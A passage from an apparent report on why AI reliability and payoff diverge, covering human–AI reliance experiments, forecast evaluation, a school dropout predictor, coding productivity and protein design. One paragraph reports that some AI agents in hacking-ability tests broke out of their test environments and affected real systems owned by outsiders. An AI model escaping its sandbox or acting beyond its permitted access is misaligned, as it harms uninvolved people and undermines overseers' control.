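An AI with a quarter of the person's clues is much less accurate than they are, but it still improves their estimates if the overlap is 40%. An AI as accurate as the person makes their estimates worse if the overlap is 80%. In the bottom right cell, the AI has all of the person's clues and some more, so the person should copy its answer. They count the shared clues twice, which gives them an error of 99 instead of 89.

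In this model, advice always helps if the overlap is below 50%. Above that, it helps only if the AI has enough clues of its own. With the values in the table, the person with AI can never beat both the person alone and the AI alone if the overlap is more than 75%. A sufficiently accurate AI does better without the person, but only because people in the model never learn to allow for the overlap. An ideal decision-maker with both sets of clues would never do worse than the AI.

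The model also assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is and ignore the overlap completely. Earlier experiments, including one in which radiologists used AI predictions, have found correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to future work.

### Measuring what an AI adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a way to estimate what an AI adds from past decisions, without having to list anyone's clues:

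complementary information value = best payoff from the person's decisions and the AI's output together − best payoff from the person's decisions alone

To estimate how much an AI's output adds to a person's decisions, an analyst trains two statistical models. One predicts outcomes from the person's decisions alone, and the other uses both those decisions and the AI's output. The estimate is the difference in payoff between acting on each model's predictions. A company could use this method to choose between two AI systems before giving either to its staff.

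To test the measure, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They built two AI systems with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them. The other used only the four features that people could understand. By the researchers' measure, the AI that used the disguised features could add 4.6 percentage points of accuracy to people's own estimates, and the other could add only 2.0.

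Participants also saw either no explanation, a standard one that listed each feature's effect on the estimate, or the standard one with highlights on features that gave the AI information people had missed in their own estimates. The table shows by how many percentage points each version reduced people's average error.

| Explanation | AI with disguised features | AI without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
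| Standard | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Standard with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All versions combined | 6.24 | 5.96 |

The paper presents the combined result as a benefit of complementary information, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). The AI with more information to add was clearly more helpful only when highlights pointed that information out. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent. The experiment therefore supports using the measure to estimate what people could gain, but not what they will gain without help such as highlights.

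In older data, people also left most of the available gain unused. Guo and colleagues analysed 34,783 predictions on four tasks, such as detecting sarcasm. AI advice reduced people's squared error by an amount equal to 12% to 37% of its complementary information value, depending on the task. In another experiment, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task, and people's first judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%.

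### When people have reasons not to choose the best answer

Someone can know which answer is more likely to be right and still choose the other. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a worker who can accept the AI's answer or make the effort to work out their own. They do best for themselves by accepting it if

AI's chance of being right > own chance − cost of effort / (gain from a right answer + loss from a wrong one)

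Suppose a worker gains $5 for a right answer, loses $5 for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out an answer at $1. They will accept the AI's answer unless their own would be at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right. A worker who would be right 75% of the time therefore accepts answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time. An employer with more at stake may be worse off as a result, as in Huang and colleagues' model of delegation.

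Concern about appearances can push workers the other way. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation and, if it differed, either kept their answer or switched. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $10 and could win a second job at $20, based partly on a score from a human resources specialist.

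Almog randomly assigned a third of the workers to have the specialist see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again, so they had no obvious reason to hide their use of AI.

| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance on AI |
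|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but they were no more accurate and no better at choosing when to switch. Almog simulated workers in the private group randomly rejecting 14% of the recommendations they had accepted. In the simulation, their average gain from AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

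Before seeing the AI's recommendations, no worker was more accurate than the AI, so the baseline was following it every time. The average worker fell short of that baseline by about 6 percentage points when reliance was private and by almost 9 when it was visible.

Almog then tried to find out what the workers were worried about. Workers could choose one strength for the company to mention in public feedback on their work. When the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records did not change how often they followed the AI.

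The workers' worry was reasonable, judging by how they rated each other. Almog asked those who returned for the second job to rate one another, and paid them partly according to how accurate the colleagues they rated highly were. Workers penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. This penalty may not be pure prejudice, since a worker who reached the same accuracy with fewer switches probably had better first answers.

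The effect may be larger or smaller in longer jobs, or in workplaces where managers encourage the use of AI. In Almog's model, a reward for using AI also lowers accuracy, because workers then accept recommendations even when their own answers are more likely to be right. To estimate reliance and discrimination losses, a company has to record people's first answers and whether they changed them. But if the managers who decide on pay and promotion can see those records, staff may start rejecting good advice to look more confident.

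## When reliability and payoff point in different directions

When people gain little from AI advice, it is often because they follow it in the wrong cases. But even when people handle a system's outputs sensibly, its reliability can be a poor guide to payoff, because an accurate system can be worth almost nothing and one that is usually wrong can be worth a great deal.

### A less accurate system that pays more

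Suppose a company is choosing between two AI systems to answer routine requests. A right answer gains it $10. A silent error, meaning a wrong answer that isn't flagged as doubtful and that someone acts on, loses it $200. System A is right 95% of the time, and all its errors are silent. System B is right 85% of the time, but it flags another 14% of its outputs as doubtful and makes silent errors in the remaining 1%. Each flag costs $2 because someone has to review and discard the output.

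| Per 100 tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from right answers | $950 | $850 |
| Cost of flagged outputs | $0 | $28 |
| Loss from silent errors | $1,000 | $200 |
| Payoff | −$50 | $622 |

System A loses 50 cents per task and System B gains about $6.20, although A gives ten more right answers per hundred. The ranking depends mostly on the cost of a silent error. If that cost were below $32, A would be the better choice. The cost of a flag matters much less, and would have to reach $50 before A matched B.

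The ranking also depends on nobody checking A's answers. If someone could check every answer for $2 and catch every error, A would gain $7.50 per task, more than B can earn with or without the same checks. At $10 per check, A would be back to losing 50 cents, while B would still gain $5.10 if staff checked only its flagged outputs. The two options are equal when a check costs about $3.50, so a company should buy the more accurate system if its checks cost less than that, and the system that flags its own errors if they cost more.

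### Small errors in the wrong direction

A forecast can be accurate by the usual measures and still lead to bad decisions. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well on standard measures of error, such as root-mean-squared error. They found only very weak relationships between these measures and the profits that forecasts could bring.

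Profit was more closely related to whether a forecast got the direction of change right. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a guide for university teachers, explains this with an extreme example. Suppose a price rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5 and is wrong by 1. Another always predicts a rise of 100.5 and is wrong by 100. Their mean squared errors are 1 and 10,000, so the first forecaster looks far better. But an investor who followed the first would sell just before every rise, while one who followed the second would buy.

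Accuracy still matters in this result, because predicting the direction of change correctly is a kind of accuracy. The investor in the example needs to know only whether to buy or sell, but a factory manager who ordered stock using the second forecast would end up with 100 unwanted units every period. Even for an investor, predicting the direction correctly most of the time isn't always enough. Someone who gains $1 on each of nine correct predictions and loses $20 on a tenth, wrong one is $11 worse off.

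AI forecasters raise the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 1,367 real events from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They measured each model's Brier score, its calibration and the return someone would have earned by trading on its forecasts, because no single metric captures how good a forecast is.

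Scores for reliability and payoff can disagree. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance of the event is 85%. A forecast of 80% is off by 5 percentage points and gives a trader no reason to buy. A forecast of 95% is off by 10 points, but a trader who believes it will buy the contract and gain 5 cents on average. The more accurate forecast has no value to the trader here because it repeats what the market price already shows, just as AI advice adds little when it overlaps with what a person knows. The 95% forecast is also risky, because a trader who trusts it may bet far too much.

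Yang and colleagues found small calibration errors and promising returns for many models. But as an event's outcome approached, the models' forecasts adjusted to new information more slowly than the markets did. A trader who acted on those forecasts at that stage might lose money to people who had already seen the news.

### Accurate predictions with no clear benefit

A prediction can be accurate without leading to anything useful. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, such as test scores and family income, to predict whether they would finish high school on time. It gave each student a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About 11% were labeled high risk.

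Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions with what happened to about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The scores' discrimination was 0.80; random guessing would get 0.5.

The scores were poorly calibrated and consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. This does little harm if schools use the scores only to decide whom to help first and the order is right. But the order was wrong between some groups. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating on time, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students closer to 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped White students before non-White students who were equally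 at risk.

Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and below the cut-offs between risk labels to find out whether the labels helped them. Being labeled high risk rather than moderate risk raised a student's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Being labeled moderate risk rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that also included zero.

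Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so roughly 7,000 per grade would get the high-risk label. If the label affected them all equally, 4.8 points would mean about 340 extra graduates a year, with an interval from 140 fewer to 830 more. This extrapolates from students near the cut-off to the whole group, but it shows that the data are consistent with both a useless system and a very good one. The comparison could also have missed a real benefit if counsellors looked at the scores and ignored the labels, because they would have treated students on either side of the cut-off alike.

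Schools may not have known what to do with a warning. The state recommended that they prioritize high-risk students, and it offered training. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state never explained how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students got between 2012, when the system started, and 2023, when it ended. Without those records, no one can tell whether the extra help didn't work or students never received it.

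Trials of similar systems elsewhere also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that began in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. Schools that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

Schools may also have learned little from the scores that they couldn't have learned more easily. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Among students at the same school, the available data on individuals were only weakly related to graduation. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have raised graduation rates at least as much by choosing students based on the characteristics of their schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that such predictions would be just as reliable and much easier to act on.

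If they are right, scoring individual students had almost no benefit over listing struggling schools, however well the extra help worked. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate, and nobody has tested the alternative in a trial. They also warn against applying the argument to places such as New York City, because it relies on the large differences between Wisconsin's districts.

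### Gains that shrink before they reach anyone

Even when people act on an AI system's outputs, a later stage of the work can limit the benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

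| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager would report a gain of 180% by counting commits but 30% by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues think the difference comes from human work such as reviewing code and preparing releases, which AI sped up much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (how easily one input can replace another) of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. A value well below 1 means extra code is of little use without extra human work.

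A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit is. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights for the two inputs,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Raising code alone to 2.8 raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. With code at 2.8, doubling human effort as well would raise output to 2.3 times its original level. A company in this position would gain almost nothing from a better coding model but a lot from faster review.

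The gains may shrink further after release. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four online marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may have been of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where a program with ten users can be very valuable. Developers chose whether to adopt the AI tools, so some of the estimated effect could come from other changes in their work.

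Results from a single company look better at first. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They followed 802 developers and compared each one's output before and after adopting AI. To account for general trends, they also looked at colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

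The firm reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. The additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that the firm later reversed stayed flat.

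This agrees with the GitHub study, where pull requests also more than doubled. A merged pull request is still several steps from reaching a customer, and He and colleagues call it only a proxy for productivity. The target also left out the effect on code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated tools reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The flat reversal rate is reassuring, but it misses faults that nobody has noticed. The firm also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had built many of its projects recently. Gains were small in its older projects, so a company with mostly old code should expect smaller gains.

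### When most outputs are wrong

Low reliability matters much less when failures are easy to discard. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 had designed new proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, including some linked to cancer or immune diseases. Such proteins can, for example, block a harmful signal. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 designs and that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

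An employee who was wrong nine times out of ten would not last long in most jobs. Here, a failed design costs little more than the test that exposes it. If a check catches every failure and each output costs c to produce and check, the payoff is pB − c, and using the system pays when

success rate > (A + c) / B

The formula for break-even accuracy no longer includes the loss L, because testing prevents anyone from acting on a wrong output. Suppose a laboratory test costs $500, a protein that binds is worth $50,000, and pursuing one that doesn't bind would waste $500,000. If the alternative is to do nothing, the system needs a success rate of 91% to break even without the test, but only 1% with it.

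A laboratory doesn't need every design to work, since one good protein may be enough. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing 26 gives a 95% chance of at least one success. At $500 per test, that costs $13,000. But the number of successes varied widely between targets, from 18 for the easiest to one for the hardest. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, a laboratory would need 10 tests for the easiest and about 190 for the hardest to have the same 95% chance.

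The test has to be more accurate when successes are rare. Suppose it approves every good design and 5% of bad ones. If 35 of 322 designs were good, it would also approve about 14 bad ones, so 71% of the approved designs would be good. If only 1% were good, that share would fall to 17%, and the laboratory would need a second test to sort the approved designs.

These conditions are less common than they might seem. The company answering customers' emails can't use the same approach, because checking a reply carefully takes almost as long as writing one, and a good reply gains the company only $10. For proteins, binding is also only an early step in developing a medicine. A protein that binds may still be useless as a medicine for reasons the test doesn't cover, and later tests on animals and people are much slower and more expensive.

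The payoff also depends on how well the alternative performs. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported higher success rates, although OpenAI points out, according to Infobae, that these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* acknowledges that specialised models helped supply the proteins' chemical sequences and choose which ones to test. The 10.9% success rate was therefore measured after many weak designs had been removed, and GPT-6.2 alone would probably have done worse.

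A laboratory that already has good specialised software may therefore gain little from GPT-6.2 on this task. GPT-6.2's advantage is that researchers can give it a new kind of task by changing the prompt, whereas specialised models often need new software or more training. GPT-6.2 also did much better when it started from something that already worked. When it redesigned parts of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions still bound to their target. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, called the work proof that the approach is feasible and stressed that key stages still need specialised systems.

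### Good records that hide rare losses

If reliability is such an uncertain guide, a company might prefer to look only at its results so far. That can mislead it too. Suppose each use of an AI agent gains $8, but one use in 2,000 also causes a loss of $20,000. The average loss is $10 per use, so the expected payoff is −$2. Yet the chance that 1,000 uses pass without a loss is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 61%

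If 100 companies each used the agent 1,000 times, about 61 would therefore make $8,000 without a single loss, about 30 would suffer one loss, and about 9 would suffer two or more. The average result across all 100 companies would be a loss of $2,000. Someone who heard only from satisfied customers, or read only their published success stories, would think the agent was clearly profitable.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a manager thought it equally likely that the loss occurs once in 2,000 uses, which makes the agent a bad deal, or once in 10,000, which makes it worth $6 per use. After 1,000 uses without a loss, the manager should be only 60% confident that the agent is a good deal. The agent breaks even at one loss in 2,500 uses, and ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 7,500 uses without a loss.

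Reliability tests can find such problems much sooner if testers know what might cause them. Pan and colleagues recommend an engineering method called accelerated testing, in which testers create the conditions most likely to cause a failure. Suppose the $20,000 loss happens only when the agent processes a duplicate customer record. Duplicates turn up in one use in 200, and the agent mishandles one in ten of them. A tester would need about 6,000 ordinary uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 29 trials with duplicate records. This works only if someone suspects that duplicates are a problem, and a failure nobody has imagined will still take thousands of uses to appear.

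Stories about past failures can help people decide what to test, but they can't show how often a failure happens. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely include the number of times people used the system without trouble. Ten known failures could be alarming in 1,000 uses but excellent in ten million.

### Losses that fall on other people

A longer record doesn't help if the losses never appear in it. Suppose the $20,000 loss falls on a stranger instead of the company that uses the agent. The company gains $8 every time, and its records will contain no losses even after a million uses. The total payoff is still −$2 per use, because strangers lose an average of $10 per use.

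Several recent incidents followed this pattern, such as the Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice about fares. Pan and colleagues also mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government. It contained apparent AI errors, including references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court. The consultants benefited from any time saved in writing the report, while the client was the first to bear the risk of relying on false information.

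AI agents can harm people who have no connection with the user. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on tests of agents' hacking abilities. Some agents broke out of their test environments or used an open internet connection to affect real systems. The developers learned something useful from the tests, but the owners of those systems, who had not agreed to take part, bore any damage and repair costs. Because the testers had weakened or switched off ordinary safeguards, the incidents don't show how often agents would do this in normal use.

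Outsiders can gain as well as lose. If a designed protein led to a new medicine, patients might benefit by much more than the company earned, and the company's accounts would understate the payoff. A company can reasonably leave small effects on other people out of a quick calculation. But it can't use a good financial record as evidence that its AI is harmless, because the record would look the same if the AI's errors were harming other people.

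### Was reliability measured too narrowly?

Many of these reversals may arise because accuracy is the wrong measure of reliability. Pan and colleagues count passing a doubtful case to a person as a success. By that measure, System B succeeds in 99% of cases and System A in 95%, so the more reliable system is also the more valuable one. They would also count a right answer based on faulty reasoning as a failure, since the same reasoning could produce a wrong answer next time.

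They also judge reliability for the whole system, including the people in it. In one of their examples, an AI assistant finds an outdated maintenance procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have broken, but the result is wrong. A company that tested only how well the assistant summarised documents would have found no problem.

A broader measure of reliability explains Leitch and Tanner's result fairly well, because investors needed a forecast that was reliable about direction. It doesn't help much with Wisconsin's schools or the GitHub developers. Better calibration wouldn't have shown whether schools could help the students they identified, and cleaner code wouldn't have given the developers more time to prepare releases. Extending the definition of reliability to cover these things would make it another name for payoff, and a buyer could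 no longer use one company's reliability figures to estimate the payoff at another.

The opposite view is that only outcomes count. Leitch and Tanner's result lends it some support, since a firm has little reason to care about the mean squared error of a forecast that makes it money. On this view, a company should measure its profits, a school its graduation rate and a hospital its patients' health, and leave reliability scores to engineers. Measuring outcomes tests for what people want, and it catches problems that no test of the AI alone could find, such as overloaded reviewers.

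But nobody has an outcome record for a system they haven't used yet, and an old record may not apply after the model or task changes. Even 1,000 results can lead to the wrong conclusion, as in the example of the rare $20,000 loss. Someone who looks only at outcomes won't learn about such a loss until it happens to them.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) take a position between these views in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They discuss complementarity, where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, and argue that a record of good joint results is "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability. Such a record gives people a reason to believe that the combination is reliable, but it isn't what makes the combination reliable.

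Ferrario and colleagues give two reasons for separating reliability from complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because nobody can improve on a perfect AI, and a person who simply follows it will be reliable. It isn't sufficient either, because if a person is right 40% of the time, an AI 45% and the two together 50%, they are still wrong half the time. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want other evidence alongside the record of results, such as whether the tests covered the intended use, whether users have proper training, and whether anyone monitors the results after an update.

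Their account also explains how an unreliable AI can be part of a reliable process. In one example, a mathematics student uses a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. The student catches many of them by asking for alternative calculations, trying unusual cases and comparing the answers with a textbook. A classmate who copies the finished homework therefore has some reason to trust it, which they would lack if they copied the chatbot's answers directly.

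Joint results can also cost more than they are worth. Ferrario and colleagues propose measuring

net gain = (error rate of the better one alone − joint error rate) − λ × cost of working together

where λ is the smallest improvement that would justify one unit of cost. Suppose a forensic expert compares voice recordings and is wrong in 8% of cases, a software tool is wrong in 6%, and the two together are wrong in 5%. Working together takes an extra 30 minutes per case. If a minute costs $2 and an error costs $2,000, each minute has to prevent at least 0.001 errors, so 30 minutes should prevent 3 errors per hundred cases. The combination prevents only one, and the laboratory would do better to use the tool alone.

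Ferrario and colleagues suggest that hospitals might set a high λ because they treat staff time as especially expensive. But errors are also expensive in hospitals, and a higher cost per error lowers λ. An organisation that sets λ based only on how busy its staff are will reject joint work whose benefits would have exceeded its costs.

The account's weakness is that it gives no rule for combining different kinds of evidence. Two careful people could fill in its reporting checklist identically and still disagree about whether to rely on the system. The account does allow a small amount of the right evidence to outweigh a large amount of weaker evidence. If the agent mishandled three duplicate records in 29 deliberate trials, a manager who knew how often duplicates occur and what each mistake costs would have good reason to stop using it, even after 1,000 profitable uses.

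## Setting and revising the level of reliance

A reliance policy has to cover outputs that nobody has seen yet, so it needs a rule that can be applied to new cases. If an AI system gives a probability with each answer, an organisation can build the rule by measuring how well people decide at each level of that probability. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed this method and tested it on fact-checking. The figures below come from their August 2026 version.

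### Comparing people with the AI at each level of confidence

Suppose an AI system estimates that a statement has a probability x of being true, and its estimates are calibrated. Someone who simply follows the AI will call the statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below, so

accuracy of following the AI = max(x, 1 − x)

This is 80% when x is 80%, and also when x is 20%. Now let V(x) be the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing x. If the aim is to get as many answers right as possible, people should decide when

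V(x) ≥ max(x, 1 − x)

and the AI should decide the rest. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the AI. The rule therefore automates only cases where people misuse the AI's estimate or their own knowledge. An organisation can estimate V(x) from past decisions that people made after seeing the AI's estimate, as long as it later learned the right answers. It doesn't need to know why people went wrong.

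Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 Americans, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and more accurate answers also raised their chance of winning $20.

On average, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by following GPT-4o. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was 81%, they were right only about 79% of the time, and when it was 24%, they were right only about 73% of the time, compared with 76% if they had followed the AI. People beat the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, so the best policy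 is to let people decide those statements and follow the AI on the others.

### Testing five policies

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy. The researchers used the first group's results to predict each policy's accuracy. The accuracy figures in the table include the AI's own decisions, and the times are people's time averaged over all statements.

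| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
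| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, but two differed from them at the 5% significance level. In one of these, people made every decision with the AI's estimate, as the first group had, so the gap reflects differences between the two groups, not a fault in the method. In the other, people without the AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easier for people.

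Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy and cut people's time by more than half. Showing people its estimates on the remaining statements then added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V(x) is nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so people did about equally well whichever number in that range they saw. A company in this position could skip designing a display for the AI's estimates.

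Accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher when people decided the uncertain statements without the AI's estimate than it would have been if GPT-4o had decided everything. This mixed policy took 16 seconds of human work per statement, or about 19 minutes for each additional correct answer. It is therefore worthwhile only if an error does more harm than losing 19 minutes of someone's time.

An organisation might prefer to train people to use the AI better instead of taking cases away from them. The experiment suggests that this training should address overconfidence. Participants gave too much weight to their own evidence, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Telling these participants how good the AI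 is would therefore have done little. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so the right training may differ between amateurs and professionals.

Another possible fix is to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people follow it more, but this would help only until people learned to discount the exaggerated numbers. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that accuracy would reach 74.7% if people never noticed. After they adjusted, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest estimates.

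### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

If V(x) describes people and not the AI, an organisation can reuse it when a better model comes out. For 5,000 of the statements, Agarwal and colleagues kept V(x) from their first experiment and replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web.

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
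| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mixed policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements given to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who made every decision with the AI's help would do slightly better than the AI alone if it were GPT-4o, but more than 3 points worse if it were GPT-5.6 Sol. The best mixed policy still gives people about one statement in seven, but it does only slightly better than full automation. Most of those statements have estimates near 33% or 69%, where people are hardly more accurate than the AI. If people spent as long on each one as before, each extra right answer would take them roughly half an hour.

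No one has tested these predictions on people using GPT-5.6 Sol. The predictions assume that someone who sees an estimate of 60% does equally well whichever model produced it, which could be false if the statements on which a stronger model is still uncertain are also harder for people. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answer differed from the answer key, and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 cases. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4%, which further weakens the case for human involvement on this task.

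### What the rule assumes

The method needs calibrated estimates, although an organisation with enough past results can correct a model's raw estimates. It also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, seeing 70% must affect their accuracy in the same way whether the AI is sure of 70% or can't tell whether the chance is 50% or 90%. This assumption fails if people and the AI draw on much the same evidence, but in the experiment their judgments were only weakly correlated after controlling for whether the statement was true.

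The main analysis also counts only the share of right answers, so it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose accepting a false statement carries a loss of 4 and rejecting a true one a loss of 1. Break-even accuracy for accepting a statement is then 80%, so the AI should reject one that has a 75% chance of being true. Its hardest cases are then near 80% instead of 50%, and people may be most useful there. To check this, the organisation would have to record which kind of error people make at each value of x, since V(x) combines the two.

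The cost of people's time changes the rule in a similar way. People should decide only if

V(x) − max(x, 1 − x) > cost of a person's decision / cost of an error

At x = 50%, people in the experiment were 12 percentage points more accurate than the AI. If a decision takes 44 seconds and labor costs $20 an hour, each decision costs about 24 cents, so assigning even these statements to people saves money only when an error costs more than $2.

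### When a trial is worth its cost

Measuring V(x), or any other payoff, takes resources, so a trial is worth running only if its result could change what someone does.

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks to do, and a new AI system is equally likely to be one that gains $2 per task or one that loses $3 per task. Adopting it without testing it has an expected payoff of 1,000 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3), or −$500, so the company should leave it alone and get $0. If a trial could show for certain which kind of system it was, the company could adopt it only if it was good. The company would then have a 50% chance of gaining $2,000 and otherwise get $0, so the trial is worth up to $1,000.

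Real trials can give the wrong answer. If this one gives the right verdict with probability r, whether the system is good or bad, then

value of the trial = 0.5 × r × 2,000 − 0.5 × (1 − r) × 3,000

A trial that is right 80% of the time is worth $500, but one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. The less accurate trial still gives the company some information, but it has no monetary value because a good result would leave the company only 60% sure of the system, and adopting the system at that level of confidence just breaks even.

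The value of a trial also depends on what the company already believed and how many tasks remain. If the company was already 90% sure that the system was good, adopting it without a trial would be worth $1,500 on average and adopting it after a perfect trial $1,800, so the trial would be worth at most $300. If the odds were even but only 50 tasks remained, a perfect trial would be worth at most $50. A company that expects to replace its model in a few months should therefore spend less on evaluating the current one, unless much of what it learns will apply to the next.

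Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, also uses the value of perfect information as a ceiling on what a company should pay for information, then estimates the value of the specific pilot being considered, which can be far below that ceiling. In a shadow run, an AI system processes real cases but nobody acts on its outputs. A shadow run can reveal the system's error rate, but not how much time staff would save or what they would do with the outputs. Srivastava therefore treats it as providing no information about value, though a company might still pay for one to learn about risk.

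It also helps to decide in advance which results would lead to adoption and which would end the trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) warns that a pilot without such conditions can become a recurring cost. In the example, a company that would adopt the system whatever the trial showed has wasted the money it spent on the trial.

### Language models that buy the wrong tests

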